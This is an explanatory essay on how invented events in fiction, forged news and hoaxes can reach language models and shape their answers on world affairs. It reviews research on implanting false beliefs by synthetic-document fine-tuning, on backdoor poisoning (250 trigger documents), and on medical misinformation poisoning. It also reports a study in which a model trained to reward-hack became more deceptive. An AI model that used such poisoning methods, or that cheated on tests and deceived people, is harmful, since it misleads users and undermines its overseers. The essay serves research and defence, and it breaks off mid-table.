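# How invented events written as fact shape what language models say about world affairs

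## What kind of text is at issue, and how does it reach a language model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, get their information about world affairs from text written by people and other programs. Some of that text describes events that never happened. Novelists and defence analysts write imaginary wars in the form of official reports, propagandists forge news stories, and pranksters trick officials into conversations that news media then quote. Such writing often surrounds a fabricated event (a specific occurrence, with a time and a place, that did not happen) with real people, locations and citations. Researchers want to know whether a model that takes in this material then answers as if the event had occurred. This matters to anyone who asks a model about a war, especially governments that take its advice.

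Much of this writing serves a political purpose, and scholars of international relations call the stories involved strategic narratives. *Strategic Narrative* (Miskimmon, O’Loughlin and Roselle, 2018) defines them as tools with which states and other political players try to build "a shared meaning of the past, present and future" of world affairs, to shape how people and governments behave at home and abroad. An earlier article, *Strategic narrative* (Roselle, Miskimmon and O’Loughlin, 2014), divides such a story into actors, a setting, a conflict or action, and a resolution. In the War on Terror, one of the article's examples, the actors are the states that protect people and the terrorists who threaten them, the setting is a worldwide battle for security, and the implied resolution comes through military force and surveillance. Some narratives describe the whole international system in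 this way, while others give a single state its character and goals or make the case for one policy.

A narrative can meet the definition without containing a falsehood. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Barack Obama acknowledged that the United States had helped to overthrow an elected Iranian government, and Miskimmon and colleagues argue that recognizing this real grievance made room for agreement. A fabricated event supplies a narrative's conflict, the thing somebody did to somebody else, which the rest of the story then explains. The term's originators write mainly about states, but it also fits an analyst who invents a war to warn a government, because the analyst is also telling a story about the future to change what readers do.

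### Four kinds of text

The disclosed scenario, the most open of the four, is fiction or forecasting about future events that its author plainly labels as invented. *Ghost Fleet*, a novel by P.W. Singer and August Cole, describes a future war among the United States, China and Russia. Officials passed it around the Pentagon, according to The Verge's *This is how a leading arms expert imagines a North Korean nuclear attack* (2018). The same article reports that Bill Clinton, after reading a thriller about a terrorist with an engineered virus, asked aides and members of the FBI to look into the science. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published on the web in 2025, is written as a dated forecast, with invented companies alongside real governments. Readers can take all these works seriously as arguments because they know the events are invented.

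Forged news is made to look like the work of a real outlet. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and alleged that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video, but the magazine never ran the story. When NPR asked about the claim, the chatbot Meta AI attributed it to *Le Point* and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

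A hoax, by contrast, tricks a real person into creating a genuine record. Chernobrov, a media scholar at the University of Sheffield, describes a prank call in which a Russian duo posed as the former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko and got Samantha Power, the former head of the American aid agency USAID, to talk about aid to Ukraine and Moldova. Russian media and some international outlets then presented fragments of the call, with Power's real voice, as evidence.

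Slanted accounts contain no invented events. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), cites a press release from China's state broadcaster CGTN for a documentary on the Iraq War. CGTN timed it to coincide with President Biden's 2023 Summit for Democracy. Both the war and the summit were real, and CGTN made its argument by placing them side by side.

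Miskimmon and colleagues separate disinformation, which is deliberate lying, from misinformation, which they call accidental lying. A disclosed scenario is neither when its author publishes it, but it can become misinformation later if a person or program copies part of it without the label.

### A specimen: Jeffrey Lewis's imaginary commission

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, published *The 2020 Commission Report on the North Korean Nuclear Attacks Against the United States* in August 2018. It is a novel in the form of an official inquiry, modelled on the 9/11 Commission Report. Facini (2018) summarises the plot in a review of the same title for the Arms Control Association. In the novel, North Korean air defence crews shoot down a South Korean airliner by mistake in March 2020. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, orders a missile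 strike in response without consulting Washington. Kim Jong Un, cut off from communications, takes a taunting tweet from Donald Trump as confirmation that an invasion is coming. He launches nuclear weapons at South Korea and Japan, and later at American cities, where 1.4 million people die immediately.

Lewis surrounded this invention with a great deal of fact. In *The Terrifying Truth in Jeffrey Lewis's Novel on Nuclear War*, Chan (2018) counts more than 250 citations and puts the mixture at 80 per cent fact and 20 per cent imagination. Lewis even based the tweets on real ones, taking Trump's posts about Democratic politicians and health care and making them about Kim, as he explained in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* interview, *How the coronavirus outbreak is like a nuclear attack* (Lewis and Krzyzaniak, 2020). "Ideally, the transition from reality to fiction is seamless," he said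 in Vice's *This Nuke Expert's Terrifying Novel Is the Warning We Need Right Now* (2018).

| Element of the novel | What is real | What Lewis invented | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airliner | The Busan to Ulaanbaatar route; a known Airbus A320 power fault, with a citation to American safety investigators | The power loss on this flight and the shootdown | Chan |
| South Korea's response | A 2017 defection during which South Korean soldiers could not return fire; the 20 minutes staff needed to assemble during a 2010 shelling | The crisis in which officials draw on these precedents, and the missile strike | Chan |
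| Trump's tweets | Much of the wording | Kim as their subject, and the nuclear crisis around them | Lewis and Krzyzaniak |
| The victims' stories | Accounts by survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings and of 11 September | The attacks that the characters describe | Facini |
| The document itself | The 9/11 Commission as a model | The commission and its findings | Vice |

The tweets and the survivors' stories are the difficult entries, because they are real words placed in a false setting. A reader who checked each citation would confirm the air route, the aircraft fault and the 2010 timetable without learning whether an airliner was lost in March 2020.

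A person holding the book has many other signs that it is fiction. Its subtitle is "A Speculative Novel", and the publisher sold it as speculative fiction. Leonard's review for the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions the subtitle before praising the commission format as a literary device. Facini found that Trump's behaviour sometimes tips into parody, which is a subtler cue. In 2018 the date alone was enough, because the events are set in March 2020. Anyone who lived through that month also remembers that there was a pandemic but no missile attack.

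Some of the packaging of *The 2020 Commission Report* instead presents its invented events as fact. According to Author Wars' catalogue listing, even the preface is part of the fiction. Penguin's sales page opens with "America lost 1.4 million citizens in the North Korean attacks of 2020" and then presents the book as an authorised government report. A version of the same text in an online bibliography, under the heading *The 2020 Commission Report on the North Korean nuclear attacks*, names Lewis as the leader of the panel, so even the author's name becomes part of the story. By contrast, the description on the site of MAHB, a Stanford-based network, tells readers that Lewis "created a fictional Commission Report". Whether a web page warns readers that the book is fiction therefore depends on which description it copied.

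A passage quoted on its own can lose the signs that it is fiction. Chan's review quotes a paragraph about crowds walking out of the ruined cities, in which "the escape routes were littered with the bodies of men, women, and children". The paragraph doesn't include the subtitle, the caricature of a president or the author's name. The review introduces it with the words "Lewis writes", but an extract that begins one line lower leaves them out. A sentence about 21 March 2020 was obviously a forecast when Lewis wrote it, but when a program processes it years later, it has the form of history. The name of the publication isn't a reliable sign that a text is factual either, since Lewis told The Verge that the project grew out of a fictional piece he had written for *The Washington Post*.

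All this concerns what the text of a passage loses. The reviews and interviews contain no evidence that any model has mistaken Lewis's war for a real one.

### From web page to answer

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer by two routes. The first is the model's training, which happens long before anyone asks a question. A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually open account of how one family of models was built, reports a pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources. The weights keep patterns from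 this text but not a list of the pages it came from.

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose software visits web pages and stores copies in a free public archive. Its November 2026 archive alone holds 2.2 billion pages. The crawler finds pages partly through sitemaps, the directories that many sites publish for this purpose. DFRLab found that it saves a page's code without running the scripts in it, so if a site loads its articles by script, the archived pages don't contain them.

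A page in the archive may never reach a model, because developers discard most of what they collect. *CuraWeb* (2026) started from 184.9 billion documents that Common Crawl had gathered between 2013 and 2024. Extracting the main text, keeping what a classifier recognised as English and removing exact duplicates left 41.4 billion documents. Blocking spam and adult sites then left 39.1 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) added filters for prohibited content and for quality. These steps sort pages by language, repetition, address and standard of writing, so a fluent, heavily footnoted commission report would probably pass them all. Removing exact duplicates would also do little about a passage that ten reviewers had quoted, since each review is a different document.

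The same processing can strip away the cues that a human reader relies on. *CuraWeb*'s extraction step removes headers and footers, where a site may well print a label such as "fiction" or "opinion". It uses Resiliparse, which, according to *CORTEX* (2026), does not reliably recover structured details such as the publication date, so the *CORTEX* team added a second tool. In a long text, a label can also be separated from the events it applies to. During most of its training, *Olmo 3* processed text in windows of 8,192 tokens. A 300-page novel would fill more than ten of these, so the words "A Speculative Novel" on the title page would not be in the same window as the destruction of a city in a late chapter. A later stage of training did use longer documents.

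A model in ordinary pretraining also usually doesn't see the address a page came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) write in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that language models "process all content as equivalent samples". They tested an alternative, placing each page's domain name above its text for the first 90 per cent of training and leaving it out for the rest. One of their models, with 1.6 billion weights, performed as well as an ordinarily trained model while using a third less data. It also learned to link addresses with kinds of content. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9 per cent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with that of 4chan, a forum notorious for offensive posts.

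An ordinary model, trained without the labels, also wrote less abusive text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, so "equivalent" is a little too strong. Models pick up some sense of source from the text itself. An address that the researchers had made up for a non-existent quiz site improved scores too. The trained model responded to what the name looked like and could not check whether the site existed. The models were small, and the team ran each experiment once, but the result bears directly on forgery because forgers supply convincing names.

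After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of texts, for example to make it follow instructions. This changes the weights again, so it can also introduce new claims. The trained model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data cover little or nothing. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, for instance, came out in April 2026 but drew on Common Crawl data only up to October 2025.

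Retrieval, the second route, can supply text published after the cutoff. When a user asks a question, the chatbot searches the web and gives the model pages or parts of pages along with the question. The weights do not change. A forged story can therefore affect an answer within hours of publication if the search finds it, and can stop doing so once the search leaves it out. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, may reach models by either route. DFRLab says a company can block a bad site from its search results, but can correct false material in the weights only by training the model again from the start. The second claim is probably overstated, since further fine-tuning or a good retrieved page can also correct an answer, but blocking a site is simpler.

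Retrieval preserves some cues that pretraining loses. The system has the address of each page it fetches and can show that address to the model and the user. But it may deliver only the paragraph that best matches the question, and a paragraph from the middle of Lewis's book would match a question about North Korean missile attacks in March 2020 very well.

### Event belief and stance

In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine had done the damage. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All of them rejected the premise. A model that accepted it and offered reasons for the attack would have shown a false event belief, which is a tendency to answer and reason as if a particular event had happened. A model could also correctly name Russia as the attacker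 but still tell the story in Moscow's favour through its choice of words or background. That would be a matter of stance, meaning which side an answer favours or blames for the war. A model could also hold the false belief without taking Russia's side, for example by wrongly accepting that Ukraine hit the monastery but excusing it as an accident.

This distinction matters when reading the evidence, because many studies measure only stance. NPR describes research in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders to questions in Chinese than to questions in English. *"The architect of the invasion" vs. "a symbol of resilience"* (2026) examines how four chatbots framed Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the war in Ukraine. Such differences in tone or framing can arise without any invented events.

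When applied to a model, "belief" is a convenient word for a pattern in what the model produces, and it implies nothing about conviction or awareness. A single answer is weak evidence of such a pattern. NPR and NewsGuard asked the chatbots about each false story in two ways, with a neutral question about whether it had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. A model that goes along with the leading question but answers the neutral one correctly may only be following the user. A model can also affirm an event when a forged page is in its context and deny it once the page is removed, in which case the belief is not stored in its weights. To learn more, researchers have to test belief depth, meaning how much a claim affects the model's other reasoning and whether the model still asserts it when challenged.

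## Does training on invented events make a model believe them?

When a chatbot repeats a false story, its answer rarely shows whether the model learned the story in training, found it in a search, or guessed. To test whether training alone can make a model believe in a false event, researchers create false material, train a model on it, and then question the model without giving it any documents. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, uses many machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true.

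Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to study belief depth. They were interested in AI safety, where a developer who could control what a model takes to be true might, for instance, replace its knowledge of dangerous subjects with plausible errors. The researchers tried several versions of each technique and reported the best, so their results show what a determined effort can achieve with full control over the training text. All of that text was produced in the laboratory, and it included no published war scenarios or state propaganda.

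### From a false claim to a trained model

One example is the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Indonesia actually became a full member that month. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

The researchers first prepare an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. For the Indonesian claim, it might explain why the government changed its mind and how the other members reacted. A single sentence would leave out these details, and a false event with no causes or effects is hard to fit with anything else the model has learned.

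A language model then turns the account into many kinds of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revises each one to agree with the account. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model only on rewordings of the account, it answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as a model trained on the varied documents, but it used the claim much less in other reasoning.

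For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents totaled about 20 million tokens. They included the ordinary pages to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The model trains by predicting the next word, as in pretraining. It is not told to accept the claim or rewarded for repeating it, but it will make fewer errors in predicting thousands of reports about Indonesia's withdrawal if its weights encode the withdrawal. The researchers then take the documents away, so anything the model asserts about the event comes from its weights.

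They compared this with two techniques that need fewer resources. The first edits the weights directly, overwriting the link between two terms so that "the capital of France" leads to Rome instead of Paris. This mostly failed, because a complicated event doesn't break down into single substitutions. The second puts the false claim into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The prompted model is a useful comparison because it shows how a model behaves when it goes along with a claim it has not learned.

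### Four classes of claim

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims and sorted them by how strongly they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. The easiest to accept were events dated after the knowledge cutoff, which nothing in the training data contradicts. They give the Indonesian withdrawal as an example of this class, but it is not one of the 24 claims and so has no result of its own. One claim they did test is that the Assad government crushed an uprising in December 2024, when in fact the government fell that month.

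The next set of false events dates from before the cutoff. These events could easily have happened, but they contradict news reports that the model has probably seen. In one, Kansas votes by 52 per cent to 48 in August 2022 for a constitutional amendment that removes abortion rights. In reality, 59 per cent voted against it. In another, Estonia's governing coalition collapses in June 2022 over military aid to Ukraine.

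The "subtle" class consists of technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Claims in the "egregious" class contradict basic knowledge. One is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Another is that Western intelligence services invented the Berlin Wall, and that builders put up the physical wall in late 1989 to support the lie.

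The fabricated events are mostly in the two classes of recent news. The subtle and egregious claims are mostly about how the world works, so the results for them are less directly relevant to imaginary wars and forged reports.

### Three measures of belief depth

A parrot could pass a test that asked only whether Indonesia withdrew. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked at generality, robustness and internal representation.

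Generality is whether a model uses a claim in tasks that don't mention it. After training a model to accept that bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, when the usual figure is 350°F, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven and answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A similar test of the Indonesian claim could ask for the combined population of the BRICS countries at the end of 2025. A model that treated the withdrawal as real would leave out Indonesia's population of about 280 million.

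Robustness is how far the model's answers still support the claim when it is challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a passage containing the claim and asked what was wrong with the passage. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Claude 4 Sonnet also judged whether answers matched the false version of events or the true one, and the researchers set ambiguous answers aside.

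The third measure looks inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something from this list. If h stands for the activations at the end of a statement, the probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

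p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers fitted the probe's weights w on 200 true and false statements about unrelated things, such as whether a named entity is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the implanted claims. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

### What the trained models did

The pattern across the four classes, as Slocum and colleagues report it, is as follows. The last column refers to a stricter probe.

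| Class of claim | Use in indirect tasks | Under challenge and debate | Could a stricter probe tell it from true statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | High, but the untrained model also scored high | Mostly held | No, for every claim |
| Event before the cutoff | High | Mostly held | No, for three of five claims |
| Subtle technical falsehood | High | Mostly held | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Weaker, and uneven between claims | Often gave way | Yes |

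The trained model held to the Kansas claim even when warned that it had been fine-tuned on something false. It answered that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48 and attributed this to "verified information". A model that had the same claim only in its system prompt dropped it and correctly reported that the amendment had been defeated. When the second model objected that so narrow a vote could hardly have triggered an immediate abortion ban, the trained model reconciled the two by citing high turnout in rural counties and opposition in the suburbs of Camden County, which appears in the synthetic account but does not exist in Kansas.

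This debate was a limited test, because the opponent argued from inconsistencies in the story and did not produce election records. Evidence had a much larger effect. When the researchers simulated a web search that returned a detailed, correct account, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. When the search instead returned the false account to a model that had never trained on it, that model was swayed about as much. Llama's readiness to correct itself was therefore part of a general readiness to accept the contents of any authoritative-looking page.

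Longer reasoning did not consistently stop the model from believing the claims. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason in writing before it answers, on six claims drawn from every class except events after the cutoff. They asked for more steps or greater rigour, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, or fixed the length of the reasoning directly. They also told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. The model changed its position while reasoning in a tenth of cases or fewer. When it did so on one of the more plausible claims, it usually moved from the truth to the falsehood.

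Slocum and colleagues give two possible explanations. The claims may be firmly embedded, or developers may never have trained these models to question what they already "know" while reasoning. The test covered only about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, a couple of pages, after which Qwen began repeating itself, so it doesn't show what a newer model would do if it reasoned for much longer and habitually checked its own premises. Among models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, the larger ones accepted the claims at least as readily as the smaller ones.

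### What the probes detected

On the ordinary probe, most implanted claims looked true and the facts they had replaced looked false, with the egregious claims again the main exception. The prompted model produced much the same result, even though it abandoned its claims under pressure. A reading of "true" on this probe is therefore not strong evidence of belief, because it cannot separate a claim that a model has learned from one that it has adopted only temporarily.

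The researchers then ran a stricter test. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic documents for 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects it had not been trained on. They fitted a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The true claims served as a control because a probe that detected only the traces of synthetic documents would wrongly flag them too, so an accurate probe had to rely on a signal specific to falsehood.

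A linear classifier could tell most of the false claims from genuine knowledge, but it failed on every event after the cutoff and on three of the five before it. Plausible recent events, the kind that a forger or a scenario writer would invent, were the hardest for it to distinguish. A more complex classifier might succeed where this one failed.

Even when a probe can tell implanted claims from true ones, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves them. When Slocum and colleagues examined what such a probe was responding to, they found features associated with false statements and conspiracy theories. They also found a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and others that respond to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been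 responding partly to style. The link with hypotheticals suggests that a model may store some implanted claims partly as "what if" material, though the claims that gave this signal were mostly implausible ones.

### How much the untrained model already accepted

Scores for events after the cutoff were high partly because Llama's answers already fitted many of the false events before it was trained on any false documents. Slocum and colleagues say in a footnote that they started from real events that were newsworthy and surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government. The false version was then often the one in which the surprise didn't occur. A model whose data end before December 2024 would probably say that Assad is in power.

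The published scores also leave out refusals, which further complicates the comparison. When asked open questions about these events, the untrained model declined to answer half the time, on the ground that they fell after its cutoff. The trained model declined only a fifth of the time. As a hypothetical example, if each model faced 100 questions, and the false version appeared in 80 per cent of the untrained model's answers and 95 per cent of the trained model's, the untrained model would affirm the false event 40 times and the trained model 76 times. Taken alone, the trained model's high score exaggerates the effect of training, but the small gap between the two scores hides a large increase in how often a user would see the false story.

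A sharper test would ask about details that no model could guess. In the synthetic version of the Syrian uprising, the rebel commander Abu Mohammed al-Golani is reportedly killed on 8 December 2024, but he actually became Syria's president. A model that mentioned his death unprompted would have learned it from the documents. Another flaw is that at least one entry in the list of after-cutoff claims, on the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, describes something that did happen. It's unclear what false version the model learned in that case.

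Prior plausibility mattered outside this class too. The researchers measured how much probability the untrained model gave to the false option in a two-way choice, and on most tests this accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well training implanted the 24 claims. By this reasoning, Jeffrey Lewis's war of March 2020 should be hard to implant in a current model, because it conflicts with a great deal of text about that month. A scenario dated after a model's cutoff, as much of *AI 2027* was for the models of early 2025, would be much easier to implant, even if it were no more convincing, because the model has seen no later news that contradicts it.

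### Documents that announce their own falsehood

In the side experiment in *Believe It or Not* that most resembles a disclosed scenario, the researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of exactly which points were untrue. The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

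When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model cited the disclaimer and answered that they were false. But it apparently did not apply this ability to use the disclaimer while learning to predict the text. If the same holds for fiction, a subtitle such as "A Speculative Novel" would do less to prevent a model from believing the events than a human reader might expect, even where the processing that strips labels from web pages leaves it in place.

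Slocum and colleagues did find a different kind of label that worked, an instruction to pretend that the false account was true. They trained a model on conversations that opened with this instruction, then removed it and asked their questions. The model did not treat the claims as true. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. The instruction was less effective when it opened documents instead of conversations.

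Published fiction falls somewhere between these cases. A novel has signs throughout that it is fiction, such as dialogue and characters' private thoughts, whereas the laboratory documents had a single notice at the top and imitated factual writing below it. Lewis's book imitates an official report for most of its length, so it is closer to the laboratory documents than most novels are. No one has tested whether a model learns the book's events as fact or as the contents of a story.

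### From the laboratory to the web

The laboratory documents differ from the web in ways that should make false beliefs easier to implant. One difference is concentration, since half of all the fine-tuning documents assumed a single claim. Twenty million tokens equals about 200 novels the length of Lewis's, but would make up only roughly one token in every 300,000 of a pretraining mixture the size of Olmo 3's.

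The documents were also consistent. In comparisons between different versions, results improved most when the documents agreed with the underlying account and stated the claim directly. Realism and the apparent standing of the people and institutions named mattered much less. Web text about an invented event is seldom so consistent. Reviewers of a novel repeat its plot but identify it as fiction, and fact-checkers quote a forged news story in order to deny it.

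Finally, nothing in the fine-tuning contradicted the claim. Llama had presumably seen accurate reports of the Kansas vote, but only earlier, in pretraining, and the synthetic documents overrode them. Ordinary pretraining data mixes true and false versions, and Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models tend to adopt the more frequent claim, which for a prominent event is likely to be the true one.

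These differences matter less when the event is obscure. An invented skirmish at a remote border post, reported by one group of websites and ignored by everyone else, would be in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages. The text about it would be consistent and uncontradicted, much like the synthetic documents, though far less plentiful. The experiments show that ordinary next-word training can give a model a false belief about an event, and that this belief can shape its other answers and persist when challenged, but they do not show how often training on web text has this effect.

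A political story also usually includes more than one event. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they studied isolated facts rather than larger systems of connected beliefs and values. A strategic narrative is such a system. Their experiments are relevant to a fabricated event within the narrative, but they did not test whether training changes a model's stance.

### Can anyone measure a model's beliefs?

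Some researchers doubt that tests like these reveal anything as stable as a belief, mainly because a model's apparent beliefs change with the context. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so either test alone would have been misleading.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, collect other cases. When they told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to talk it out of that identity. In more theatrical scenarios, such as one in which the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Belief and role-play can look alike in a model's behavior, but the researchers suspect that the plausible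 prompt changed what the model took to be true, while the implausible one only led it to play a role.

They had hoped synthetic document finetuning would solve this problem by giving researchers a model with a known belief. They concluded that it doesn't, because checking whether the training worked requires the same uncertain tests as checking any other belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger reuse the three measures of depth and also accept that behaviour alone cannot prove belief.

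The objection applies to probes too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 and tracked its readings over a conversation. In one test they replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious. The readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the model's consciousness reversed, so that answers first classed as false were now classed as factual, even though the model's weights had not changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may have been taking on a role that the conversation suggested. They saw a much weaker shift when the preceding text was a story openly framed as science fiction. This is rare direct evidence that a fictional frame can matter, though it concerns text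 in the model's context rather than text it was trained on.

Slocum and colleagues respond by combining measures that fail in different ways and by testing directly whether the trained model is only pretending. If it were, it should behave like a model instructed to pretend. The two models behaved alike on simple questions, so those questions are weak evidence of belief. When told to scrutinise its reasoning, the pretending model gave up the claim far more readily. The researchers also devised situations in which the false answer would cause real harm, which developers train models to avoid. In these situations the pretending model often returned to the truth, while the model trained on documents kept to the false version for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff.

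That last test also helps with a philosophical difficulty, which is that inferring a model's beliefs from its actions requires some idea of its desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a survey of whether AI systems can have mental states, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Smith and colleagues point out that observers can usually assume an animal wants food and safety, and work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, they are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. A scenario that sets the false claim against harm avoidance supplies one plausible goal, which makes the model's choice more informative. This still assumes that harm avoidance works as a steady goal in every context.

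Despite their doubts, Smith and colleagues still want to talk about beliefs. They take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of attribution and finds it useful for predicting different outputs, but concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call it belief. *AI Wellbeing* goes further and argues that almost all the philosophical theories it considers would allow language agents to have beliefs.

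For invented events, the practical view is enough, and the nature of belief can be left open. A government analyst who asks about Indonesia and BRICS needs to know whether the model will leave Indonesia out of a trade estimate or defend a withdrawal that never happened. But on this view, a result holds only for the kinds of situation that someone has tested. It therefore makes more sense to report what a model does in each situation, for example that it relies on a false event when drafting but drops it when shown a good source, than to give it a single score for belief.

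The three measures don't cover what happens when a model is trained further. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used the same Llama model and about 56,000 synthetic documents to implant a view instead of an event. The documents presented reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to get credit for work it hasn't done, as acceptable behaviour that helps developers find bugs. The model passed tests of belief depth adapted from *Believe It or Not*, including debate. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. It became more willing to deceive and cause harm than a model that had never seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. If the view had guided its learning, the model should have treated cheating as harmless and behaved well elsewhere.

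The method did steer later learning as intended when the documents linked cheating to ethical positions that the model had not already associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. If this is true of events as well as views, a fabricated event that a model knows nothing about would again be the easiest kind to implant and the most likely to influence what the model learns afterwards.

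## How much text does it take, and how far does the false belief spread?

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each false claim, far more text than most invented events attract. When they varied the number, belief usually began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens, and kept growing as they added more. Less plausible claims needed more documents. For plausible claims, using fewer distinct documents and repeating them to keep the total amount of training the same weakened belief only slightly. But for one egregious claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the score on open questions from 80 per cent to 50 per cent.

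Those figures come from fine-tuning. A pretraining experiment produced a much smaller number, 250 documents, which is easy to mistake for the amount of text that creates a false belief.

### What 250 documents changed

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise.

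This worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The doctored documents made no false claims about the world, and the experiment did not measure beliefs. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of documents for two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests, which also appeared only after a trigger. They mention "belief manipulation" as an attack that other researchers have described, but they did not test it. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

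There is reason to expect that planting a false belief will often take more documents when the training data contains more accurate text on the subject. False accounts of a famous battle have to compete with accurate ones, whereas the trigger phrase in a poisoning experiment appears nowhere else in the training data, so the clean documents teach the model no competing response to it. In a data void, where little has been written on a subject, a small, fixed number of false documents might be enough, but that is an inference from the design of the experiment.

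The effects were also fragile. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. In a smaller test, the behaviours learned in pretraining disappeared after the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, the form most people use.

### An absolute number or a share of the data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues trained models on false claims. According to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, they inserted machine-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, which is close to a fabricated event because it reports research that nobody carried out.

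Researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with misinformation about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that these 2,000 articles led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that, with the same share of the data replaced, over 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on clean text, so the 4.8 per cent increase is the better guide.

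Alber and colleagues then estimated that a similar attack on a larger model, Llama 2, would take 40,000 articles. Llama 2 is an older model from Meta, trained on 2 trillion tokens. This projection assumes that misinformation must keep the same share of the data to have the same effect. If the absolute number mattered instead, as it did for the trigger phrases, 2,000 articles would still be enough. The gap between the two estimates widens as training collections grow. The last row below extends the calculation to Olmo 3, again assuming 500 tokens per article.

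| Training text | Articles needed if the share matters | Articles needed if the number matters |
|---|---|---|
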